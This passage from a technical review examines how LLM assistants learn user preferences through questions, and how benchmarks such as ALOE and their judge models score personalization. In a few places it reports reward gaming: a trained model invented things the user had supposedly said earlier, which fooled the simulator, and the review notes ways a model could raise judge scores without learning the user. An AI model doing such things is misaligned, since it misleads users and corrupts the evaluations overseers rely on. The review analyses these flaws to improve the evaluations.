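For example, in a three-turn conversation with γ = 1, the probability of Maureen's true type might start at 0.3, stay there after a generic tip, and rise to 0.9 after a question. The first two bonuses are then 0 and 0.6. The potential resets to 0 when the conversation ends, so the last bonus is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 and the total is −0.3. If the assistant learned nothing, the bonuses would be 0, 0 and −0.3, with the same total. If the designer doesn't reset the potential at the end, the first conversation has the higher total, so the assistant has a reason to finish with an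 accurate guess even when the guess doesn't improve its replies. That may be desirable in a personalization system, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The bonus changes the timing of the feedback. The assistant receives the 0.6 at the turn where it asked the question, so the learning algorithm doesn't have to work out from one final score which turn deserved the credit. The assistant also can't profit from confusing the user model and then correcting it, because it loses as much in the first step as it gains in the second. Zhao and colleagues instead reward the accuracy of the profile at every turn. A fact learned at turn 2 of 10 is rewarded nine times, so their system favours asking early.

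Wan and colleagues tested the method in two domains. In exercise recommendation, where the right suggestion depends on the person, the bonus significantly improved personalization. In education, where a simulated teacher adapted its lessons to students with different learning styles, the method generalized better than ordinary multi-turn RLHF. They report that the method maintained conversation quality in both domains.

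Both domains suit the method because the types describe what the assistant needs to learn for its task. In open-ended chat, however, the assistant would be rewarded for asking about the cat if the user model included pet ownership. If the potential Φ measured only the user model's confidence, not its accuracy, an assistant could also earn the bonus by steering Maureen into behaving like a stereotype.

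### Working out the rest of a profile from a few answers

Preferences tend to be related. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns how preferences are related from complete preference profiles, then uses this to question new users without further training.

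One version of CAPE sorts users into hidden types. After each answer, it updates the probability of each type z by Bayes' rule:

P(z | answers so far) ∝ P(latest answer | z) · P(z | earlier answers)

Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. A conversational tone appeals to 90% of casual users and 20% of formal users, while formal definitions appeal to 10% of casual users and 80% of formal users. If a new user says no to a conversational tone, the probability that they are casual drops from 50% to 11%, and the probability that they want formal definitions rises from 45% to 72%, even though they were not asked about definitions.

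To choose a question, CAPE can calculate its information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the type:

I(c) = H(z | answers so far) − E_v[ H(z | answers so far, and answer v to c) ]

Here c is the preference in question and H is entropy. In the example, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. It falls to 0.68 bits after a yes, which has a probability of 55%, and to 0.50 bits after a no. Asking about tone therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.40 bits on average, and CAPE compares this figure with the average reductions from other questions.

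The main experiments used a simpler model, which predicts each preference from the stated ones by linear regression. It has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models it was compared with have 8 billion.

#### Why rewards at the end may teach slowly

Bose and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can need exponentially many samples to learn the same skill if its only feedback comes at the end of each conversation. With 20 preferences to ask about and five questions, an assistant can choose among

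20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480

sequences of questions, and a sixth question would multiply that number by 15. Each practice conversation returns one score, which doesn't reveal which of the five questions helped. A complete profile, by contrast, supplies a separate label for every preference. The number of profiles CAPE needs grows in proportion to the number of preferences, user types and possible answers, and doesn't depend on how many questions the assistant may later ask.

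The argument is convincing for a learner that treats every sequence as unrelated to the rest, but it doesn't establish that all reinforcement learning faces the same exponential growth. That growth would have to come from the term for the policy's complexity, which the bound in the paper's appendix leaves unspecified. A language model can also generalize, so what it learns about asking for the level of detail first may carry over to asking for it second. The claim is also limited to rewards that arrive only at the end, whereas the curiosity reward gives feedback at every turn. Bose and colleagues suggest that the most informative remaining comparison would be to train a policy on per-turn information gain while holding CAPE's belief model fixed.

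#### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Bose and colleagues used problems from four sets, covering medicine, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. The problems have clear answers, but the simulated users differ in how they want the answer explained. Each problem comes with 20 to 30 possible preferences, and a user typically cares about two to four of them. CAPE considers the 15 most relevant preferences. Each method that asks questions was given five, and GPT-4.1 then wrote the reply from the resulting profile. In the table, 0 corresponds to a reply written without information about the user's preferences, and 100 to one written with the true profile.

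| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

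CAPE beats reinforcement learning by 12 points, but its five questions add only about 5 of those points. A method that asks no questions and assumes everyone has average preferences beats reinforcement learning by 7 points overall, and does better in three of the four domains.

The instructions probably explain part of this. The reinforcement-learned model and the prompted one used the same system prompt, which tells the model to list only preferences supported by evidence from the conversation. CAPE fills in the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. A fairer test would have filled the gaps in the other profiles with population averages. The same problem affects the claim that CAPE needs far fewer questions. In the social and common-sense domains, reinforcement learning with 15 questions did worse than CAPE with one, but it also did worse than the method that asks none.

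CAPE and the reinforcement-learned model differ more clearly in the questions they ask. When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE chose different follow-ups 39 to 62% of the time, compared with 0 to 28% for the reinforcement-learned model. In mathematics, the reinforcement-learned model asked everyone the same five questions. In one medical problem, it asked all eight users about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, which none of them cared about. Training against a more talkative simulated user also led the model to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, which the simulator accepted.

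CAPE's method of choosing questions made little difference to its results. When Bose and colleagues replaced it with random choice, the average rating fell by about 0.01 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a separate comparison, chosen questions closed 24% of the gap left by using average preferences, while random questions closed 21%, which amounts to saving one question in six. Removing the learned connections between preferences hurt the results much more, and they then stayed close to the population average however many questions CAPE asked. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from improving how the system draws inferences from answers than from improving how it chooses questions.

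CAPE also has no stopping rule, since it always asks five questions. Information gain alone can't determine when to stop, because it measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the profile, not how much it would improve the reply. A developer would have to estimate that improvement and weigh it against the burden of asking another question.

All the evidence comes from simulated users, who answered briefly and consistently about a fixed list of preferences. CAPE also needs complete profiles from many people before it can start. Bose and colleagues suggest collecting these through surveys or annotation, and warn that the correlations learned from such data may reflect social biases. For example, a user could get simplified medical advice because other people with similar answers preferred it.

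### Recovering details that someone deleted

Pranav M R and colleagues start from a complete description of what the user wants and delete part of it. They use DOCCI, a collection of photographs with very detailed descriptions written by people. A language model splits each description into at least 20 details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. Its eight hidden details include a black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they face, and the blue sky.

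The assistant, Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. It questions a simulated user who has the full description and has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. It then writes its own description of the picture, and a judge model checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is the share recovered:

u = (hidden details in the final description) / (all hidden details)

If the assistant finds six of the eight details on the caution sign, it earns 0.75.

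This reward adds up the value of all the questions in the conversation. Each question's value is the expected recovery after it minus the expected recovery before it, so the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping. This leaves the final recovery minus the recovery the assistant could have achieved by guessing from the request alone, which is constant for a given request. The equivalence assumes that the assistant uses the answers nearly as well as possible.

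Training used a variant of GRPO, with groups of 32 conversations about the same request. Details that are easy to guess come up in most of the 32 conversations, so they give none of them much of an advantage. The training set had only 290 requests, and building it required no records of people talking to assistants.

In a test on 78 new requests, the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. The untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without any questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved the assistant's questioning but not its guessing.

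The trained assistant's questions were also longer, and a single question could cover several things. The researchers intended each answer to reveal at most one detail, but in an audit 31% of answers revealed two or more hidden details. The simulated user volunteered only about 1% of the details it stated. So the assistant got its results by asking, though partly by fitting more into each question.

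It is harder to tell whether the assistant learned to ask about the most important things. A language model had given every detail an importance weight, but the training reward counted all details equally. In the tests, weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.985 or higher and ranked every condition the same way. An assistant that simply collected as many details as possible would do well on both. Writing the furniture advertisement requires a different skill, recognizing that the wood of the table matters more than the breakfast.

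#### Stopping too early

Pranav M R and colleagues also let the assistant decide before each question whether to continue, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden details. The trained models stopped too early, asking on average 0.45 to 4.78 fewer questions than when the number was fixed, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. Recovery of the hidden details fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The researchers found no significant difference in recovery after adjusting for the number of questions, which suggests that recovery fell because the models asked too few questions, not because they asked worse ones.

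A likely reason is that the number of questions was always set for the assistant during training, so no reward depended on a decision to stop. The assistant learned what to ask but had no practice judging when it had asked enough.

Whether a model stops too early also depends on how much each question burdens the user. One trained model, facing users who might leave, asked 2.27 fewer questions when it could choose when to stop, and its recovery of missing details fell from 65.9% to 57.7%, or 3.6 points per skipped question. Stopping early was better for a user who would give up four points to avoid another question. A developer could train for this trade-off with the reward u − c·q, where q is the number of questions and c is the penalty for each. CollabLLM's penalty on length serves a similar purpose. If c is 0.05, a question must recover at least a twentieth of the missing details to offset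 its penalty.

Real users lose patience, so the researchers trained a second version with a simulated user who might stop answering at any point. If the limit was B questions, the probability that this user answered at most b of them was

P(patience ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

With a limit of ten questions, about 35% of users stop within the first five answers. Training on these impatient users gave no clear advantage, although the researchers expected it to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. When tested on impatient users with a fixed number of questions, the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1% of the details, and the version trained on impatient users recovered 65.9%. When the assistants could decide when to stop, the figures were 61.9% and 57.7%. The equal weights may again be the reason, because the order of the questions matters little when every detail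 earns the same reward. Impatient users also answer fewer questions, so the assistant learns less from each practice conversation.

#### A test with 76 people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan before they collected data. The analysis covers 456 sessions with 76 people, after a small relaxation of one time limit that affected three of them. In each session the participant saw a target picture, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then made one picture from the assistant's final description. Each person did six sessions in random order, three with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on patient users.

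| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the final result came to the target than the participant's own first prompt, measured by cosine similarity between embeddings. The trained assistant gained about twice as much with fewer questions, and sessions took 18% less time. Its advantage was statistically clear on all four similarity measures, including when the researchers compared sessions with the same number of answers. The advantage was clearest at three to five answers. The researchers found no significant difference in sessions with one answer or none, as one would expect if the benefit comes from the questions.

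However, questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The study didn't measure how tiring this was or whether people liked the pictures better. It's hard to tell whether a person would notice a gain of 0.007 in embedding similarity.

Participants in this study decided when to stop, and the assistant always had another question ready. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that participants left once they felt they had communicated enough, which would explain why they answered fewer questions when the assistant learned more from each one. Long questions could also have discouraged people. The simulated impatient user models neither possibility, because its patience doesn't depend on how the conversation is going. They propose simulating users who stay longer while something important remains unsaid.

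### Open questions or a choice between replies

Participants in the picture study could look at the target while they answered, but a user asked how much humour an assistant should use has nothing similar to consult. The user may still find it easy to choose between two replies. AMPLe, the system that Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) present in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, uses only such choices.

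Like Kang, they describe each user by hidden weights on a few attributes of a reply, here ones that existing scoring models can rate, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The weights add up to 1, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. AMPLe starts by treating all combinations of weights as equally likely. After every choice it multiplies the probability of each combination by

- 1 − γ if that combination predicts the choice the user made
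- γ if it predicts the other one

where γ is between 0 and 0.5 and allows for mistakes.

Suppose Maureen's preferences involve only humour and thoroughness, and w is her weight for humour. AMPLe shows her a funny short reply and a sober long one, chosen so that anyone with w above 0.5 should prefer the funny one. If she picks the funny reply and γ is 0.1, the probability that w is above 0.5 rises from 50% to 90%. If γ were zero, it would rise to 100%, and a single careless click could permanently rule out her true weight.

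AMPLe then looks for the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. In this example, that pair separates people with w above 0.72 from those below it, because half of the remaining probability lies on each side. If the user made no mistakes, every choice would halve the possibilities, leaving 1/32 of them after five choices.

The update differs from the usual Bayesian one, which multiplies by the smooth Bradley-Terry probability. Oh and colleagues show that the smooth curve can pull the estimate toward extreme users, who care about a single attribute, and that with random pairs the estimate isn't guaranteed to reach the true weights however many choices the user makes. They prove that their update converges. Their experiments cover chat replies and summaries, with choices generated from the same formula the method assumes. Real people may be inconsistent in other ways, for example by always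 picking the first reply.

A choice between two replies gives the assistant at most one bit of information, and only about attributes on the list. When an assistant asks Maureen what her letter should mention, she can bring up her knee, her grandson and the watering cans in one sentence. Asking her to choose between a humorous reply and a thorough one would not have uncovered any of these. The picture study supports using open questions for this kind of content. Summaries of its conversations suggested that the trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and that people hedged and speculated less in their answers. It makes sense to ask open questions about facts and goals, which people can usually state, and to offer examples for style, which people recognize more easily than they describe.

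AttriFy, the system in *Let Me Clarify*, helps people turn vague criteria for texts, such as originality, into something a computer can score. It starts with open questions, then moves to clarifications and suggestions. It decides when to clarify by estimating how many reasonable readings a description allows, which its developers call softness. For example, an "original" essay may have a new idea, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. AttriFy keeps asking until the estimate is low enough, then writes the scoring function. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions were softer, and their ratings changed systematically after a description was clarified.

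This gives AttriFy a stopping rule that works without a list of user types. Like information gain, however, the rule measures uncertainty rather than the benefit of resolving it. For example, if the essay with the newest idea also has the most unusual style and structure, all three readings of "original" may produce the same ranking, in which case the user gains nothing from choosing among them.

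## Scoring alignment at each turn

The picture study measured how close a drawing came to its target, but a chat about tomatoes has no target. Wu and colleagues built a test for such chats alongside ALOE's training data. A judge model scores every reply in a conversation for how well it suits the user, and a line fitted through the scores indicates whether the replies improve as the user reveals more. Papers on several later systems, including RLPA, CORE and ROSA, report results on some version of this test.

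### Four numbers for one curve

The test has 100 personas, built in the same way as the training personas. Human annotators checked that they differed from one another and from those used in training. GPT-4o plays each persona and chats with the model under test for ten turns. GPT-4o also acts as the judge and scores each reply from 1 (least tailored to the user) to 5 (most tailored). The *Alignment Level* at turn k is the average over all users:

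AL(k) = (1/100) Σⱼ sⱼ(k)

where sⱼ(k) is the score of the reply to user j at turn k. The *Improvement Rate* (IR) is the slope b of the straight line a + b·k that best fits the ten values of AL(k) by least squares. With ten turns, it simplifies to

IR = Σₖ (k − 5.5) · AL(k) / 82.5

because the turn numbers average 5.5 and their squared distances from 5.5 add up to 82.5. A third number, R², is the share of the variation in AL(k) that the line accounts for. It equals 1 if all ten points lie on the line, and 0 if the line fits no better than a flat average.

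The table shows AL(k) for Qwen2-7B, a small open model from 2024, before and after Wu and colleagues trained it with SFT and DPO.

| Turn | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 3.65 | 4.93 |
| 6 | 4.13 | 4.95 |
| 7 | 4.50 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 4.65 | 4.98 |
| 9 | 4.63 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 4.98 |

The sum is easiest to work out in pairs, with turn 10 against turn 1, turn 9 against turn 2, and so on. For the untrained model it is

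4.5 × 1.83 + 3.5 × 1.69 + 2.5 × 1.77 + 1.5 × 1.40 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 20.92

and dividing by 82.5 gives an IR of 0.254. For the trained model the sum is 7.65 and the IR is 0.093.

The trained model scored higher at every turn but has a much lower Improvement Rate (IR) because the scale stops at 5. A model that starts at 4.05 can gain at most 0.95 points. Even if it stayed at 4.05 for five turns and then jumped to a perfect 5, which gives the steepest fitted line possible between those two scores, its IR would be only 0.144. Wu and colleagues also attribute the lower slope to near-perfect scores in the later turns.

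To correct for this, they also report a fourth number, the normalized Improvement Rate (N-IR). It is the slope after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1:

N-AL(k) = (AL(k) − lowest AL) / (highest AL − lowest AL)

The printed formula uses the lowest and highest scores up to turn k. This would divide zero by zero at turn 1 and count every new high as 1. If we set turn 1 to zero, the untrained Qwen2 would get an N-IR of about 0.08, but the published value is 0.138. That matches the range over all ten turns, since 0.254 / 1.83 is about 0.139. The other models' published values also fit the ten-turn range.

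Normalizing doesn't solve the problem, because the trained Qwen2 still has the lower N-IR, 0.099. Dividing by the range removes the size of the improvement and leaves only the shape of the curve. A model that climbs evenly from 1 to 5 gets the same N-IR, 0.111, as one that climbs evenly from 3.00 to 3.09. A model that reaches its best score at turn 2 and stays there gets 0.055, while one that stays at its worst until turn 6 and then jumps gets 0.152. The faster learner would be better for users, yet it has the lower N-IR. A more useful measure would be the first turn at which the average reaches a fixed level. The trained Qwen2 reaches 4.5 at turn 3 and the untrained one at turn 7.

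R² is also easy to misread because it measures only how closely the curve follows a straight line. Zhao and colleagues report a normalized R² of 0.855 for RLPA and 0.380 for GPT-4o, and interpret the lower value as weaker coherence between GPT-4o's replies and the user's profile. But GPT-4o's score rose from 14% at turn 1 to 85% at turn 3 and then levelled off, so a straight line fits it poorly. GPT-4o also had a lower N-IR than RLPA (0.068 against 0.090), even though its actual slope was steeper (5.3 percentage points per turn against 1.6).

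### Results for four models from 2024

Wu and colleagues trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all long out of date. Their scores are of historical interest, but the comparison between kinds of training is still relevant to interpreting the test. The table gives the average of AL(k) over ten turns, and the IR before and after the full training.

| | Untrained | SFT on rejected replies | SFT on preferred replies | SFT and DPO | IR, untrained | IR, SFT and DPO |
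|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.57 | 4.76 | 0.254 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.42 | 3.80 | 4.16 | 4.18 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.89 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 4.65 | 0.002 | 0.084 |

The main result is a mean relative gain of 32.0% across four models. OLMo, which started lowest, gained 61%, while the others gained 25%, 22% and 20%. Without OLMo, the mean would be 22%. OLMo also accounts for most of the benefit of adding DPO to SFT, which averages 10.0% across the models but is 26% for OLMo and less than 1% for Llama 3.

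Wu and colleagues also tested the agent data that they mixed into SFT. Qwen2 averaged 4.57 when trained on both kinds of data, 4.37 on ALOE's preferred replies alone, and 3.40 on the agent data alone. The mixture helped, though it also gave the model more examples to train on. Wu and colleagues credit the agent data with building interaction skills, because the model trained on it alone had the highest IR of the three, 0.228. But the untrained Qwen2 had an IR of 0.254, and training on agent data alone lowered its score at all ten turns. The high IR was left over from the untrained model, whose scores start low and rise a long way.

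The paper's text contradicts its own table in several places. The text gives the untrained Qwen2's average as 4.67, but the table has 3.81. It puts the other three untrained models below 3 on average with an IR under 0.01, but this is true only of OLMo. It reports that DPO improved every model's IR, but OLMo's fell from 0.094 after SFT to 0.084 after DPO. It also puts the advantage of preferred over rejected replies above 10.97% for every model, but three of the four differences are below 10%. The table is more reliable, because the turn-by-turn scores reproduce its averages and slopes.

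### Most of the gain is there at turn 1

The figures in this part are arithmetic on the published table. Wu and colleagues don't report them.

If training teaches a model to learn about its user, the trained model's lead should be small at the start of a conversation and grow as the user reveals more. The table compares the lead at the first and last turns and shows how much each model's alignment score rises between them.

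| | Lead at turn 1 | Lead at turn 10 | Rise from turn 1 to 10, untrained | Rise from turn 1 to 10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.18 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.68 | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The average lead hardly changes, from 1.00 points at turn 1, when the model has read one message, to 1.02 points at turn 10.

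The mean slightly understates the method's effect, because Qwen2 had almost no room to improve after training. For the other three models, training increased the rise during the conversation from 0.21 to 0.54 points, so about a quarter of their final lead built up after turn 1. Mistral provides the strongest evidence of learning, since about half of its lead appeared after turn 1. Llama 3 provides the weakest, because the trained model rose by only 0.23 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error for a difference between two turns is about 0.22.

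A lead at turn 1 could come from a general change in style, such as shorter and warmer replies. The copies trained on rejected replies help test this, because GPT-4o wrote those replies without the persona. Training on them still raised the average of three of the four models and left Mistral's unchanged. The effect was especially large at turn 1, where these copies led the untrained models by an average of 0.56 points, more than half the lead from the full training. Imitating GPT-4o's ordinary replies could therefore produce much of the early gain.

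Defenders of the method can reply that a first message already shows something of the person who wrote it. GPT-4o, when playing the user, is told to choose a topic from the profile and a tone from the personality. When Maureen opens by joking that she has killed the tomatoes again, she reveals a hobby and a sense of humour. A model that jokes back has already adapted to her at turn 1. The rejected replies don't rule this out, because GPT-4o had read the same message and may have matched its tone without being told to.

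That defence doesn't apply to RLPA, whose replies satisfied the judge 62% of the time after the user had said only "Hello". In a separate 70-turn conversation test, Zhao and colleagues also asked RLPA's model to write the user's profile, which scored 9 out of 100 at turn 1 and 53 at turn 50. A reply can evidently score well when the model has learned almost nothing about the user.

The "Hello" test results are more favorable to ALOE-style training. The SFT and DPO models that Zhao and colleagues trained failed almost every time at turn 1 and improved only as the user revealed more, while the untrained model was still at 9% at turn 5. This could mean ALOE's lead at turn 1 depends on what the first message contains. But one of the judge's criteria is relevance to the user's interests, which is hard to meet before the user has brought up a subject, so part of every model's improvement after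 the greeting may come simply from having a subject to discuss.

ROSA, the method in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, also starts with no lead. It updates the model only after feedback on a reply, so the adapted and ordinary versions of Qwen3-8B both scored 2.93 at turn 1, and ROSA's whole lead arose during the conversation. This doesn't establish that the model learned about the user, because the feedback was the judge's own score, rescaled so that 1 became −1, 3 became 0 and 5 became +1. If the judge likes short replies from any assistant, ROSA can train the model to write them within a few turns, raising its score without the model learning any of the user's preferences.

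The ordinary Qwen3-8B's scores in that experiment also rose in almost the same way as the untrained Qwen2's in 2024. It averaged 3.78 against Qwen2's 3.81, and both ended at 4.70, although the judge was now GPT-5.6. The other three models in 2024 hardly improved without training, so the steep rise may be typical of Qwen models.

### What the judge reads

ALOE's judge receives the user's whole profile and personality, the latest message, and the reply. It doesn't receive the conversation so far. Its instructions list three criteria:

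1. The style of the reply suits the user's personality.
2. The content is relevant to the user's profile.
3. The reply is human-like, engaging and concise.

Because the judge has the full persona, it can reward a reply for using facts that the user never mentioned. Suppose an assistant answers Maureen's first message by asking whether the accordion has been keeping her from the watering. The judge may consider the question well tailored because the accordion is in her profile, but Maureen would wonder how the assistant knew about it. ALOE's extractor was designed to keep such replies out of the training data, but nothing in the test penalizes them.

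The judge also misses mistakes because it doesn't see the earlier conversation. If the assistant asks Maureen at turns 2, 4 and 6 how often she waters, the judge sees an engaging, relevant question each time and can't tell that the assistant has forgotten her answer. Nor can it give credit for remembering something she mentioned five turns earlier, unless that detail is also in her profile. The test therefore measures fit to the persona much better than memory or attention.

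The third criterion doesn't depend on the user. Assistants score higher for brief, lively replies, even with someone like Maureen, who enjoys thorough explanations. ALOE's preferred replies were concise by design. GPT-4o, the judge, also wrote them, so a model trained on them may score well partly because its prose resembles the judge's.

With 100 users, an AL of 4.98 means that the judge deducted two points in total, so the score could barely rise any further if Qwen2 improved. ROSA's 4.99 at turn 10 has the same problem.

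#### Checking the judge against people

Wu and colleagues had three annotators score 50 replies each, five from every turn, on the same scale from 1 to 5. They then compared each annotator's scores with GPT-4o's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

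Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments against those of human annotators on a sample of 300 replies. Both approved 124 replies and both rejected 137. The model alone approved 21, and the annotators alone approved 18. They agreed on 261 replies, so p_o is 0.87. Since each approved a little under half of the replies, they would agree about half the time by chance, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.74.

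Wu and colleagues' average kappa was 0.789, which is usually considered strong, but the sample was only 50 replies. If chance agreement was around 30%, the margin of error is about 0.14. Five replies per turn are also too few to check whether the judge is as reliable late in a conversation as early on.

The annotators rated how well a reply suited an invented person. High agreement means only that GPT-4o judges this much as other outside readers do. The person described might still disagree with all of them, but this can't be checked because that person doesn't exist.

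### Whether judge models recognize personal fit

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on a narrower task, choosing which of two replies suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from the LaMP-QA dataset, each asked by a different user. For each question, the dataset lists about five points the user wanted the answer to address. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that addressed these points and one that avoided them.

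Five annotators rated all the replies. For personal fit, the preferred replies averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected replies also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. These gaps are far smaller, but they mean Ma and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that the two kinds of reply differ only in personal fit.

The table shows how often each judge chose the right reply. A random choice would be right half the time.

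| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no information about the user | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no information about the user | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no information about the user | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, given the user's points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The judges in the first three rows saw only the question and the two replies. Without any information about the user, even a perfect judge would have to guess wherever tastes differ. These scores are better read as the share of personal preferences that match general good sense, though the abstract presents the best score, 75.94%, as evidence that judges struggle with personalization. In one example, a user had a problem at work and wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. Most people would prefer the reply that encouraged a planned conversation to the one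 that stuck to technical details, regardless of who was asking.

The near-perfect result in the last row also needs some caution, because Gemini-3-Flash wrote the replies from the same lists of points that it later used to judge them. A different judge, Qwen2.5-32B, did almost as well when it had the points, preferring the same reply as the human annotators in 97.5% of pairs.

When Ma and colleagues gave general-purpose judges ten of the user's past questions instead of the list of points, accuracy fell below the baseline without any information. They attribute the drop to the judges' training, which had never included such histories. They then trained a separate model, the planner, to turn the history into a list of likely points for the judges. Accuracy recovered and often exceeded the baseline. Among judges trained specifically for personalization, a description of the user helped those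 built on Llama 3.1 8B in 12 of 15 comparisons but often hurt those built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

ALOE's judge is in a similar middle position. It has a compact description of Maureen, which is more direct than ten old questions, but it still has to infer what a self-mocking retired bus driver would want from a reply about tomato leaves. The results suggest that giving the judge a list of what she wants from this particular reply would make its scores more trustworthy. They don't establish how accurate it would then be at fine distinctions, because Ma and colleagues' pairs were written to be far apart, while trained models' scores on ALOE often differ by a few tenths of a point.

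#### A style shortcut for judges

Ma and colleagues also tested whether simple classifiers could pick the right reply from style alone. They trained the classifiers either on each reply's use of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", or on five measures of form, including length and punctuation. The classifiers picked the right reply in 61 to 65% of cases. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but 65% is well above chance and almost equals GPT-5.1's result on the arts questions. The classifiers had some advantage in this comparison, because they had trained on pairs from the benchmark and GPT-5.1 had not.

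Their second check is more convincing. They had a language model reword every reply while keeping its meaning, then tested six reward models again. No model's accuracy changed by more than about two percentage points, so these six don't seem to rely on the exact wording, even if the replies differ in style. Both checks would be easy to run on ALOE's pairs, where the difference in style is probably larger.

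#### From a better judge to a better assistant

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may be a poor guide for training. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to steer a small language model, either by choosing the best of 16 replies or by training it with PPO, and measured how well its replies covered the users' points. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy, about 54%, but produced the second-best assistant with both methods. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and assistant performance was 0.26 for choosing among replies and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

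### Several tests under one name

Later papers changed the judge, the scale and sometimes what was scored, so ALOE results from different papers can't be ranked together.

| | Judge model | What the ALOE score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fit of each reply, from 1 to 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues (RLPA) | GPT-4o | Share of replies that meet all five criteria |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (profile updates) | GPT-4.1 | Accuracy of the preferences inferred by the model |
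| Zhang, Li and colleagues (CORE) | GPT-5.1 | Fit of each reply, from 0 to 100 |
| *Test-Time Policy Adaptation* (ROSA) | GPT-5.6 | Fit of each reply, from 1 to 5 |

The 87.5% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report and CORE's 82.9 measure different things. Untrained models score very differently across the versions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 8% on Zhao and colleagues' version, while Qwen3-4B scored 70.8% on Zhang, Wang and colleagues'. Qwen3-4B is newer and somewhat larger, but Zhao and colleagues' all-or-nothing scoring probably explains much of the gap.

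Their version fixes two of the original's weaknesses. The judge reads the conversation so far, and one criterion penalizes replies that only repeat what the user has written or offer shallow praise. But the criteria still reward brevity and include whether the user feels curious about the assistant, so a useful reply can lose points for its tone. The judge's instructions use a long, accurate explanation of why a soufflé failed as the example of a bad reply, even though the user in the example loves cooking and had just mentioned the failure.

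Zhao and colleagues also built a harder version, Extended ALOE, with 74 users from another persona collection and no fixed list of profile fields. RLPA averaged 52.7% on it, down from 73.4% on the original. They write that RLPA leads on all three measures, but GPT-4o has a higher average in their table, 54.7%. Even on this version, RLPA scored 49% at turn 1, when the user had written only "Hello". It rose to 67% at turn 10, while the DPO model peaked at 53% at turn 5 and then fell to 23%.

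### Controls that would separate learning from style

The simplest control is to take the conversation away. At each turn, the model under test writes one reply with the whole conversation in view and another with only the latest message. The judge scores both, and the difference is the benefit of having listened:

B(k) = AL(k) with the conversation − AL(k) with the latest message only

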